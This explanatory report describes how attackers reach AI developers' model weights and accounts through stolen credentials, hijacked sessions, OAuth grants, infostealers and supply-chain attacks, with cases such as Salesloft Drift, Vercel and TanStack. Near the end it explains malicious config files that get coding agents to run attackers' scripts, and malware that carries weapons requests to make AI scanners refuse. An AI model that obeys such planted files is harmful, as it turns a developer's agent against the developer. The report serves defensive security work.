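# How AI systems are compromised through identity, endpoint and credential infrastructure

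## What an AI developer's infrastructure consists of and which credentials open it

AI developers train machine-learning models and sell access to them. Most of the work runs on the same kinds of equipment that other software firms use, such as laptops, cloud accounts, shared storage, and servers that build and publish code. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Someone who wants to copy the weights, alter the model or run it at another's expense may not need to attack the model itself, because a credential can be enough. A credential is anything that proves to a computer system who is making a request, such as a password, key, token or certificate.

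How often intruders get in this way depends on which cases are counted. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) traced first access to an identity problem in 83% of the intrusions into cloud and online software services that Google's incident responders handled in the second half of 2025. This broad category comprises phishing (31% of all cases), compromised third parties (21%), stolen credentials (21%), malicious insiders (7%) and poisoned software packages (3%). Inside Google's own cloud, flaws in third-party software accounted for 44.5% of entries and weak or missing credentials for 27.2%. Neither count is specific to AI developers. But an intruder who enters through a software flaw still has to get from that machine to something valuable, and the credentials stored on it are an obvious way to do so.

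### From training data to the customer's key

The data used to build a model is kept in cloud storage, and the code is kept in a repository, often on a hosting service such as GitHub. Researchers reach both through an identity provider, a system that checks employees' logins and confirms their identity to other services, so that one login gives access to many services (single sign-on). Programs also need credentials. For example, a build server, which automatically tests, packages and publishes software, holds credentials to the repository and to wherever the finished package is published.

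Training happens on a cluster, a large group of machines that work on one job. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's research cluster, which is built on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses Microsoft's Entra ID as its identity provider and Kubernetes to distribute jobs across machines. A researcher starts a job under a personal login. The job then has to read data and save results unattended for days or weeks, so it runs under a machine identity, an account that belongs to a program or server instead of a person. Cloud companies call one common kind a service account.

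The training job periodically saves the current weights to storage as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not lose the whole run's progress. Each checkpoint is a working but unfinished model, which the training job and the researchers who test or refine it can read. At OpenAI in 2024, an employee who wanted to open storage that held weights needed approval from several people through an internal service named AccessManager, and the permission expired after a set time unless renewed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds encryption, multi-factor login and detailed logging, and counts training data and customer data as critical assets alongside the weights.

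When a checkpoint is ready for release, the developer adds it to a model registry, a catalogue that the deployment software uses to fetch the current version. Write access to the registry matters more than read access, because anyone who can change the entry can choose which weights customers get.

Inference servers then load the weights into memory and answer requests. They also run under machine identities, which must be able to read the weights in usable form. Customers reach these servers only through an inference API, a service that lets programs send requests to a model and charges by use. They identify themselves with an API key, a fixed string that works until it expires or someone revokes it. The key gives access to the model's answers but not to the weight files.

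Model weights are of little use offline, as OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* points out, because developers need them online to serve customers' requests and for further training. Attackers can therefore always target the infrastructure around the weights and the credentials that open it. The American research institute RAND (2024) lists five environments in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. In the last of these, the other organisation's administrators also hold credentials to the weights.

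### What the credentials are

A person logs in with a password and usually a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key. The service then gives the browser a session token, most often a cookie, which the browser sends with each request to prove that the user has logged in. A thief who has the token can therefore skip both the password and the second factor. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens, take cookies from the files and memory where browsers keep them. It states that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system.

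An OAuth grant lets one application act on an account in another. For example, an employee might let a note-taking tool read a work calendar. The tool holds this permission as a token, whose scope lists the actions and data it covers. This keeps the employee's password from the tool, but the company now depends on how well the tool's maker guards its tokens.

Programs authenticate with secrets, credentials that software stores and uses. Developers usually put them in environment variables, named settings that the operating system passes to a running program. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for customers, explains that a developer can put an API key in a variable named ANTHROPIC_API_KEY and the company's client library will read it automatically. Any other code running in the same program can also read the variable.

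The same guide distinguishes API keys by the identity they act as. A personal key acts as one user and stops working when that user leaves the organisation. A service account key acts as a machine identity. An older type, the workspace key, has no user or machine identity and keeps working after the employee who created it leaves.

Developers can also avoid stored keys through workload identity federation, in which a program proves where it is running and gets a short-lived credential. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes the steps. An administrator decides which outside token issuer to trust, which details a token must contain, and which service account the program may then act as. At run time, the program presents a signed token from its own platform. A token from GitHub's build service, for example, identifies the repository and branch that the job came from. OpenAI verifies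 the signature, checks the details against the administrator's rule, and returns a temporary access token whose permissions cannot exceed those of the service account. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes much the same scheme, and adds that each program gets its own audit trail, where many programs used to share one key. Anthropic warns that if a long-lived cloud credential can still produce the platform tokens, stealing it defeats the scheme.

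Most of these credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), an internet standard, describes how to tie a token to a cryptographic key instead. The client generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the server ties the token to the public one. Every request must then carry a fresh signature over the request's address and method, the time and a digest of the token. Only the private key can produce that signature, so a copied token is useless without the key.

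Google's Chrome browser applies a similar idea to logins. It creates a private key in a security chip, and nobody can export the key from the chip. Participating websites issue only short-lived cookies, which Chrome can renew only by proving that it holds the key. Ackerman and colleagues announced the feature for Chrome 146 on Windows in April 2026 and said a later release would add macOS. Google claims that session theft has dropped significantly where websites use the feature, but it has not published a figure.

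A bound credential stops a thief who has copied the token to another computer, but it does much less against one who is still on the victim's machine. Malicious code running inside the client can ask for signatures just as the legitimate program does. Fett and colleagues put that case outside the scope of their standard because they think there is most likely no feasible defence at that level.

### How access passes from one system to the next

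One credential often leads to another, so a company cannot tell from a list of credentials what an intruder can reach. Google Cloud describes a typical case in which intruders used stolen GitHub tokens to open code repositories, found application and database tokens there, and used those to enter further systems.

An access graph represents every account, machine and secret as a node, with an arrow from A to B when control of A gives control of B. An attacker who controls one node can therefore gain control of every node that can be reached from it by following the arrows, however long the path.

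This report takes the idea from *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), a Microsoft study that used a graph of machines, accounts and security groups. The researchers built it from eight and a half days of one organisation's records in March 2007, and it had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million arrows. From 981 of 1,000 randomly sampled machines, an intruder could go on to take over more than 1,000 others. Thousands of individually reasonable decisions about permissions added up to this exposure. Companies still use such graphs, and SpecterOps (2025), which sells software for the purpose, recommends them for finding and closing what it calls attack paths.

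Here is a small invented example with six nodes. An engineer has a laptop and a company account. A contractor has an account too. Both accounts may edit the scripts that the build server runs. The build server holds a copy of the training credential, the secret with which training jobs read and write checkpoints, because someone once wanted an automatic test of each new checkpoint. The sixth node is the weights. (The training machines also hold the credential, but they need it, so the example leaves them out.)

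| Arrow | Why control passes along it | Nodes that still reach the weights if the company removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop → engineer's account | The browser holds a session token | Engineer's account, contractor's account, build server, training credential |
| Engineer's account → build server | The engineer can edit its scripts | Contractor's account, build server, training credential |
| Contractor's account → build server | The contractor can edit its scripts | Laptop, engineer's account, build server, training credential |
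| Build server → training credential | An environment variable holds a copy | Training credential |
| Training credential → weights | It permits reading and decrypting checkpoints | None, but training stops |

All five other nodes currently have a path to the weights. The weights are exposed through the contractor even if the contractor has no permission on the checkpoint storage and would not appear in an audit of it.

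Suppose the company encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate key management service, as RAND recommends for all but the lowest of its five security levels. This protects against someone who steals a disk, or an administrator who can copy the files but lacks permission to decrypt them. But the graph above stays the same. Training jobs must resume from checkpoints, so the training credential has to include permission to decrypt. The build server holds that credential, so whoever controls the server can still get the decrypted weights.

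The arrow to remove is the one from the build server to the training credential, because that cuts four of the five paths without stopping anyone's work. The company deletes the server's copy of the credential and gives the server its own identity, with permission to read only a small test model. Removing the last arrow would cut all five paths, but it would also end training. Switching the build server to short-lived tokens would not cut the four paths if the tokens still carried the training account's permissions, because an intruder could keep requesting new ones for as long as they had access to the server. Binding the engineer's session to the laptop would not remove the first arrow, because malware on the laptop can act through the browser.

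Dunagan and colleagues looked for the same kind of change at full scale, searching for arrows whose removal would cut many paths without stopping anyone from doing their job. They typically found administrator rights for groups of thousands of people, and powerful accounts that logged in to machines all over the network and left usable credentials behind. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, the number of sampled machines that could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 41. Combining the two best simpler rules, which rank groups and accounts by their own connections without looking at whole paths, still left over 240. These figures were calculated from one organisation's recorded data, and the researchers themselves applied the guidelines for which changes staff could live with, so the 96% reduction suggests what is possible but was not measured in daily operation.

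Some defences change the graph in ways that a single arrow cannot show. If two people must approve access to the weights, for example, an intruder needs both of their accounts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), written after a security incident that involved the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reports removing vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges (permissions that an account holds all the time, needed or not). It also describes network controls meant to prevent one compromised job or supporting service from giving access by itself to the internet or other internal networks. These measures remove arrows from the graph. The graph shows what an intruder could do, but not how hard each step is or whether anyone would notice, and its accuracy depends on how well the developer knows where its secrets are.

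### Copying, tampering and use

What an intruder can do depends on the permissions they obtain. Copying weights or data requires read access. RAND focuses on weights because they are the product of everything expensive about developing a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The network's design is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights can take up terabytes, so a developer has some chance of detecting or blocking the transfer. OpenAI's research cluster allows outgoing connections only to destinations on an approved list. Revoking the credential does not recover a stolen copy, and the thief can run the model without restrictions or monitoring.

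Tampering requires write access to training data, code, checkpoints, the registry or the software the developer publishes. An intruder can do it without reading the weights. RAND's security levels cover theft and explicitly exclude model integrity, so a developer can meet one without having addressed tampering.

Use means running the model at someone else's expense, which requires only a customer's API key. The trade in such access is called LLMjacking. Revoking the key stops this use, but the charges already incurred remain.

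In the invented company, deleting the training credential from the build server prevents an attacker from using the engineer's laptop to copy the weights. But anyone who controls the build server can still tamper with the software it publishes. If the server's tests call a commercial model, the server probably also has an API key in another environment variable.

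## Employee logins, sessions and OAuth grants

In the invented company, anyone who controlled the engineer's account could reach the build server and, from there, the weights. Real companies try to protect such accounts by sending every login through one identity provider. This gives them one place to require a second factor and to lock out people who leave, but it also makes that single login very valuable to an attacker.

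### How single sign-on works

When the engineer opens the code repository in the morning, it redirects her browser to the identity provider because it has no password for her itself. The identity provider asks for her password and second factor. It can also apply further rules, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access, such as refusing computers that the company does not manage. If she passes, it creates a token that names her, her company, the service she wants to use and an expiry time. It signs the token with a private key that nobody else should have.

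Her browser takes the token back to the repository. The repository verifies the signature with the identity provider's public key, checks that the token is meant for this service and is still valid, and starts a session with its own cookie. The identity provider has also left a cookie in her browser. When she opens the cloud console an hour later, that cookie is usually enough for the identity provider to issue another signed token without prompting her.

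An employee proves who she is once, and her browser presents tokens for the rest of the day. An attacker can deceive her during the login, copy a token afterwards, forge a token without her, or use a permission she once gave to another application. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second factor, protects the login but does much less to protect the tokens and permissions used afterwards.

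### Stealing the login

The crudest method is credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords that leaked from other websites. MFA generally stops this, because the attacker has only the password and also needs the second factor.

Attackers often steal an employee's session with a fake login page that relays everything to the real one. The employee types her password and then her one-time code, and the fake page forwards each to the real service before the code expires. The real service then sends a session token to the attacker. Every check has worked as designed, since the password and the code were both genuine. A phone prompt that she only has to approve fails in the same way.

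Some attackers use text-message phishing to send the employee to the fake page. The text bypasses the company's email filters, and a phone's small screen shows little of the web address. Others phone the company's help desk and claim to be an employee who has lost a phone. If the help desk removes the old second factor and registers the caller's device, the attacker can pass MFA in the employee's place.

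Mixpanel, a company whose software measures how people use websites, detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. OpenAI used the software on the website where developers manage their API accounts. An attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about those developers. The dataset may have held names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and organisation or user IDs, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). Mixpanel learned of the export on 9 November and gave OpenAI the data on 25 November. In December OpenAI corrected its account to say that the theft also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

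The attacker got no passwords, API keys, session tokens or chats, so the theft did not give access to any model. But a list of OpenAI API account holders and their organisation IDs is useful for further phishing. OpenAI warned its customers to expect phishing attempts and stopped using Mixpanel.

Mixpanel revoked sessions, rotated the compromised credentials and reset every employee's password, which fits a stolen login. It has not explained what the attacker requested in the messages, whose login the attacker took, or whether MFA on that login failed or was missing. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* also noted the lack of technical information.

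### Stealing the session

A relayed login gives the attacker a session token. An infostealer can get one without a fake login page by copying the cookie from an open session. MFA does not prevent this because the user has already logged in.

The damage from a stolen cookie depends on which service issued it. The repository's cookie gives access to the repository, but an attacker who has the identity provider's cookie can get new signed tokens for every service the employee is allowed to use, unless a rule forces another check.

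Resetting a stolen password may not log an intruder out, because the repository started its session after one signed token and may not check with the identity provider again until that session ends. The company also has to end the open sessions, as Mixpanel did when it reset passwords. Salesloft, which makes sales software, had its own breach, and its security notice page, *Trust Center*, lists shorter sessions on internal systems among the repairs. Shorter sessions give a thief less time, but employees have to log in more often and may look less carefully at a fake login prompt once they are used to constant real ones.

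### Forging a token

An attacker who has the identity provider's private signing key can forge a token for any employee. The service that receives the token accepts it because the signature is valid. The attacker never logs in through the identity provider, so is never asked for a second factor.

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department and Commerce Department. Microsoft had created the key for consumer accounts, but a validation error led its business email service to accept it too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the theft, reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had got the key. The State Department noticed the intrusion in detailed mailbox logs, which then came only with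 Microsoft's more expensive licences.

A flaw in the identity provider can have the same effect with no stolen key. The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found one in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, in July 2025. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that Microsoft's services use an undocumented credential, the Actor token, when they contact each other on behalf of a user. The email service Exchange, for example, obtains an Actor token and wraps it in an unsigned outer token that names the user. Anyone who holds an Actor token can therefore impersonate any user in the same tenant (one customer's separate part of Entra ID) for 24 hours, and nobody can revoke the token in that time.

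The design was already risky within a single tenant. The Azure AD Graph API, an old interface to the company directory, also failed to check that the outer token and the Actor token came from the same tenant. Mollema discovered this by putting another tenant's number into a test token. He expected the API to reject the token, but it returned a message that the user did not exist, which meant it had accepted the token. When he put in a real user, it returned the data.

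So he could have used a token from his own test tenant to act as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role, in almost any organisation that uses Entra ID. He could not test the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments. Global Administrators can give themselves rights over everything their company keeps in Azure. An AI developer whose training cluster runs on Azure with Entra ID, as OpenAI's did in 2024, therefore depends on the security of Entra ID itself, however carefully its staff log in.

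The attack could also have spread between tenants through guest accounts. When a company invites an outsider as a guest, the guest's record holds the user number that the attack needed to impersonate that person in their home tenant. An intruder could have read the guest list in one tenant, entered the guests' home tenants and repeated the step there. Mollema estimated that a single Actor token would have been enough to collect the necessary information for most tenants in the world within minutes. He tested the individual steps only in his own tenants.

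Conditional Access rules did not apply to these tokens, so customers could not have protected themselves by changing their settings. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had a fix in place worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no abuse in its own records, but customers have little means of checking this because the old interface did not log what anyone read through it. Changes to a tenant usually left a log entry, but it would have looked much like an administrator's work.

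### Abusing an OAuth grant

Suppose the engineer connects a note-taking tool to her work account and approves the access it requests on a consent page. The tool receives an access token, which typically works for about an hour, and often a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens for months. It stores both on its maker's servers. The engineer may have passed MFA before she agreed, but the tool can use the tokens without passing it. So can anyone who steals them from the maker's servers, although using a refresh token may also require a secret that belongs to the tool.

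The 2025 breach of Salesloft showed that one such theft can reach many customers. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites and connect to other software, often Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. Mandiant, the incident-response firm that Salesloft hired, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, downloaded code from several repositories and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. When Salesloft published these findings, CyberScoop pointed out that the company had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

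The thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves then searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake, and Google's researchers judged that credentials were their main aim. The records included support cases, which can contain secrets that customers have pasted in. The thieves did not exploit a vulnerability in Salesforce itself, and better MFA on customers' logins would not have helped.

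Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the alert that day asked customers to reconnect the two applications but did not mention stolen tokens. Google published its warning six days later. On 28 August it added that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's email feature to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic had not been notified that the breach affected it, but it investigated and found one exposed mailbox. Its Salesforce records were untouched. Central revocation covered only OAuth, so customers who had connected Drift to a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves at that service.

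In April 2026 one employee's OAuth grant led to a breach at Vercel, which hosts web applications for other companies. The employee had signed up for an AI office suite from a small company, Context.ai. The suite's agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee used a Vercel work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer. In March an intruder broke into Context.ai's Amazon cloud environment. Trend Micro, a security company, traces that intrusion to an infostealer infection in about February.

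Context.ai closed the environment and told one affected customer. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens as well and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Closing the environment would not have invalidated any stolen tokens, because a service accepts a token until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the application that lost it no longer exists.

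Vercel (2026) describes the rest of the attack. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to take over the employee's Vercel account, and then moved into internal systems. The attacker listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, which can hold API keys and database passwords. This affected what Vercel calls a limited subset of customers, plus a small number found later. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name of the hacking group ShinyHunters offered the data for $2 million. Vercel points to the breach at Context.ai, while Context.ai points to the Vercel settings that let an employee grant so much access. Both accounts can be true, and either company could have stopped the attack. Neither explains how the attacker got from a token with certain permissions to control of the whole account. An attacker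 with a token that can read email can sometimes collect login links and password resets, but it is a guess that this happened here.

This is a particular concern for companies that build AI agents, because an agent is more useful when it can act in more accounts. Some have a specialist supplier manage the account connections, and that supplier holds tokens for the users of many products. In May 2026 the agent product Hyperagent switched off every connection that ran through one such supplier, Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) says that Composio had not confirmed access to further tokens but could not rule it out.

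### A campaign that tried several routes

Attackers can try several of these methods against the same target. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models before and after release, came under sustained attack in early May 2026 (METR, 2026). It holds confidential information from AI developers and API keys for models that are not public or that lack their usual safeguards. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been seeking access to the most advanced models. They tried credential stuffing against the services that handle METR's logins, attempted OAuth token grants, phished its staff and scanned its newly deployed services. They relied heavily on AI agents to automate the search for weaknesses.

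METR does not report that the attackers succeeded in stealing any logins. The most serious weakness required no login. METR had accidentally exposed a web address that accepted database queries, on a public website for viewing test transcripts. A bug let these queries reach unpublished data, and some output from sensitive models had been stored in that database by mistake. The attackers probed the address in passing. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

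METR found no sign that the attackers discovered the bug or read anything private. To do so they would have had to exploit it, find the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message, which METR thinks highly unlikely. That is METR's own reading of its own logs. It also admits that it took the address offline early in the campaign and restored it a few days later, still unaware of the bug. While it investigated, METR shut down nearly all its public services and even its own staff's access to sensitive data. It has since separated its public applications from its internal systems and shortened the life of its credentials. (METR also lost an API key for public models in March, in a separate incident.)

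### Passkeys, bound sessions and approved applications

A passkey replaces the password and the one-time code with a pair of cryptographic keys. When the engineer registers, her device generates the pair for that website's address, keeps the private key and gives the website the public one. At each login the website sends a random number, and the device signs it with the private key after she enters a PIN or touches a fingerprint reader. The browser lets the device use the key only for the address where she registered it. A fake page has a different address, so even if it fools the engineer, the attacker gets no signature to relay. Credential stuffing fails too, because there is no password to reuse.

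This holds only if the account accepts no weaker login method. Many services keep passwords and codes as a fallback, so an attacker can use a relaying page to tell the employee that her passkey is not working and ask for a code. Some passkeys also sync between devices through an Apple or Google account, and someone who takes over that account may be able to obtain them.

People lose devices, so every company needs a way to let in an employee who has no passkey. An attacker who persuades the help desk to use that procedure does not have to defeat any cryptography. Calling the employee back on a number already on file helps, as does having her manager confirm the request. These checks take time, and the person asking usually claims to be in a hurry. For accounts that can access model weights, it seems reasonable to make recovery slow and require a second employee's approval.

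A passkey protects the login, but the session cookie issued afterward is as easy to copy as before unless the company binds the session to the device with a feature such as Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials. Under single sign-on, each service still issues its own cookie. If the identity provider binds its sessions and the code repository does not, an infostealer can still take the repository's cookie and use it elsewhere. A company therefore has to check whether each important service supports device binding.

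OAuth grants need a separate control because they bypass both the login and the browser session. Administrators can configure company accounts so that an employee who tries to connect an unknown application sees a request form instead of the consent page. A reviewer then checks who makes the application and what access it requests, and approves or refuses it. This rule would probably have stopped the grant at Vercel, where an employee could give an unreviewed AI tool broad permissions over a work account.

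Approval would have done little to prevent the Drift theft, because companies had connected Drift deliberately for ordinary business reasons. A reviewer judges an application as it is on the day of the review, and Drift's tokens were stolen later. A narrow grant limits the damage from such a theft. In the email part of the Drift theft, the thieves could reach only the mailboxes that customers had specifically connected. Restricting the internet addresses from which a token works can also help. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known list of addresses and that they should treat any other successful connection as suspect. The thieves used other addresses, including exit points of the anonymity network Tor, so a service that enforced the list would have refused them.

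Contractors are harder to bring under these controls. They often use computers that the AI developer does not manage, and they log in through their own employer's systems. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had opened only to limited testing. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that members guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in an earlier hack of the AI training company Mercor. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks.

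Bloomberg's report relies on one person familiar with the matter, supported by documentation, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group used a contractor's genuine login, which could apparently already reach the model once they knew where to look, so they didn't need to phish anyone or forge anything. A passkey would not have blocked that login. Binding the session to a managed computer would have made the session harder to share with the rest of the forum, but the contractor could still have entered requests for them.

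## Developer machines

Binding a session to a managed computer protects the session only while nobody else controls that computer. An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop usually gains more from the systems it can access than from the files on it. In the invented company, the engineer's laptop holds no model weights, but an intruder who controls it can reach them in four steps.

If an engineer runs malware on her own machine, it can take over without a flaw in the operating system or an administrator's password. On an ordinary desktop system, every program she starts runs with her rights and can read almost any file that she can. macOS prompts her before a program opens her Documents folder, but not before one opens the hidden folders where developers' tools keep credentials. Disk encryption helps if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off, but once she has logged in, the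 system decrypts files for any program that reads them, including malware.

### What accumulates on the machine

Developers' tools save credentials so that developers don't have to log in for every command. Over time a machine accumulates many of them, including some for projects that ended long ago. The table includes SSH keys, the private keys people use to log in to remote machines.

| Item | Where it usually lies | How readable it is | What it opens |
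|---|---|---|---|
| Browser sessions and saved passwords | The browser's profile folder | Encrypted, but malware can get around this | Every service where the user is logged in |
| Cloud command-line credentials | Hidden folders such as .aws | Usually plain text | Storage, servers, sometimes the training cluster |
| SSH keys | The .ssh folder | Plain text unless the owner set a passphrase | Servers and code repositories |
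| Source code | Project folders | Plain text | Nothing directly, but it names internal systems and may contain secrets |
| Model providers' API keys | Settings files in project folders, often named .env | Plain text | Paid model access |
| Coding agents' settings | Hidden folders such as .claude and .cursor | Often plain text | Every service connected to the agent |
| Checkpoints | Download folders and caches | Ready to load | The model itself |

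The weights of the largest models do not fit on a laptop, but researchers copy smaller experimental models onto their laptops to test them. The approval rules on the company's storage do not apply to those copies.

### From infection to resale

In early 2026, criminals used the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, to spread an infostealer called StealC. Intel 471's *OpenClaw a viral AI assistant and a magnet for infostealer malware* describes a fake installer that had victims paste a command into their computer. The command downloaded and ran StealC, which contacted its operators' server for instructions and sent back the data it had collected. A label inside the malware let the operators measure how well the lure worked.

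The operators sell what they collect as "logs", with one folder for each infected machine, and give some away to attract subscribers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses a free batch that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. A doctored copy of a computer game had installed the infostealer on one machine in Israel, and that machine's log included ChatGPT session data.

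Buyers use sorting tools to pick out the session tokens for AI services from thousands of folders. A buyer loads a token into a browser built for using stolen sessions and routes the traffic through a proxy, so that the victim does not seem to have suddenly changed countries. If the token still works, the buyer is logged in as the victim.

Okta, which sells login software, concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting general Google logins. Those were on 4,144 machines and open email as well as Google's AI services. Anthropic tokens were on 404 machines, about 7%, and tokens for the coding tool Cursor were on 26. Only 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens had not expired when the batch appeared, and a service can end a session before its token expires. Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI services. But the batch was given away, and sellers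 probably keep their better material for paying customers.

Paradox.ai makes AI hiring chatbots for large companies. At the end of June 2025, malware called Nexus Stealer infected the personal computer of a long-time Paradox developer in Vietnam and took hundreds of passwords, most of them weak or reused. Krebs on Security (2025) found the malware's log through services that track stolen passwords. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox accounts of several customers, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi.

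The malware also took his password for the company's single sign-on and a cookie from a successful login that was due to expire in December 2025. Someone also appears to have offered remote access to the computer for sale. A buyer could have worked from the computer itself, so binding the session to the device would have helped little.

Paradox replied that few of the passwords were still valid and that most were on the computer only because the developer had moved them from an old one. It had also required single sign-on with multi-factor authentication since 2020. This answers the concern about the passwords well but not the one about the cookie, although Krebs on Security did not find that anyone had used it. Similar malware had infected the computer of another Paradox employee in Vietnam at the end of 2024 and stolen GitHub credentials. Both employees had repeatedly downloaded pirated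 films and television shows, which often come with malware.

A similar infection may have led to the intrusion at Context.ai and, through it, to the Vercel breach. Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* identifies the malware as Lumma. It infected the computer of an employee who had sensitive access and had been looking for cheats for the game Roblox. The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026) reports that the stolen data included Google Workspace credentials, but treats the link to the Vercel breach as a possibility.

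### What AI coding tools add

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit code and run commands. Many agents can also open tickets or query databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to external tools through small programs called MCP servers. The agent's settings file lists these servers, often with the credential for each, so one readable file can hold a GitHub token, a database password and several API keys.

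Hudson Rock reported in February 2026 that an infostealer had taken a victim's whole OpenClaw configuration. According to The Hacker News' *Infostealer Steals OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the files included the token for connecting to the agent, the device's cryptographic keys and the agent's instructions. The malware, probably a version of the old infostealer Vidar, found the files because it searched broadly for certain file types and folder names, not because it had a component made for OpenClaw.

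*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that, by September, some infostealer operators were deliberately targeting coding assistants' configuration files, which may contain API keys in plain text. The price of a stolen AI account had more than doubled during the year, giving them a financial incentive.

Coding agents also save transcripts so that a user can return to earlier work. If the agent read a secret from a settings file or the user pasted one in, the transcript may contain it in plain text. A developer who later deletes the settings file may not think to delete the transcript. The secret has also gone to the model's provider as part of the model's input.

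An agent normally runs commands with the user's rights, and those commands can come from files that someone else wrote. Google attributes one such method to a criminal group that it calls UNC6780 and others call TeamPCP. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes how the group's malware puts files in project folders such as .claude and .cursor, where they look like ordinary files. Mitchell adds that some of the group's configuration files get AI assistants to run the attackers' scripts. Most agents can ask for permission before each command, but a developer who sees dozens of these requests a day may approve them without reading them or turn them off.

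An ordinary code editor can have the same weakness without any AI. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file that makes the editor download and run code when a user opens the project folder. This matters for researchers, who often open a stranger's repository to try out a new method.

Some of the group's malware also contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, which were unrelated to what the malware did. The group probably included them so that an AI model scanning the file would refuse to continue and miss the malicious code underneath.

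### Infections at OpenAI, Mistral and GitHub

On 11 May 2026, TeamPCP put malware into TanStack, a widely used set of libraries for building websites. The malware could spread itself to other packages, and it soon reached two AI developers.

*Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that attackers infected two OpenAI employees' machines. The attackers used the machines to get into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let a computer check where an app comes from. OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates but replaced them, and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. Working with an outside forensics firm, it found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems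 or intellectual property.

OpenAI had already started to deploy a setting that would have prevented the download by making machines refuse newly published packages, but the two infected machines had not yet received it. An attack through another library, Axios, had affected a certificate for OpenAI's Mac apps at the end of March, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. After that attack, OpenAI sped up the rollout of new controls, including this setting.

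The investigation at Mistral, a French AI developer, found one affected developer device. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) explains that tampered versions of the company's client libraries were online for a few hours, and that one collected credentials from Linux machines that loaded it. Mistral found no impact on its infrastructure. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the company also confirmed a breach of a code management system, though not of its core repositories.

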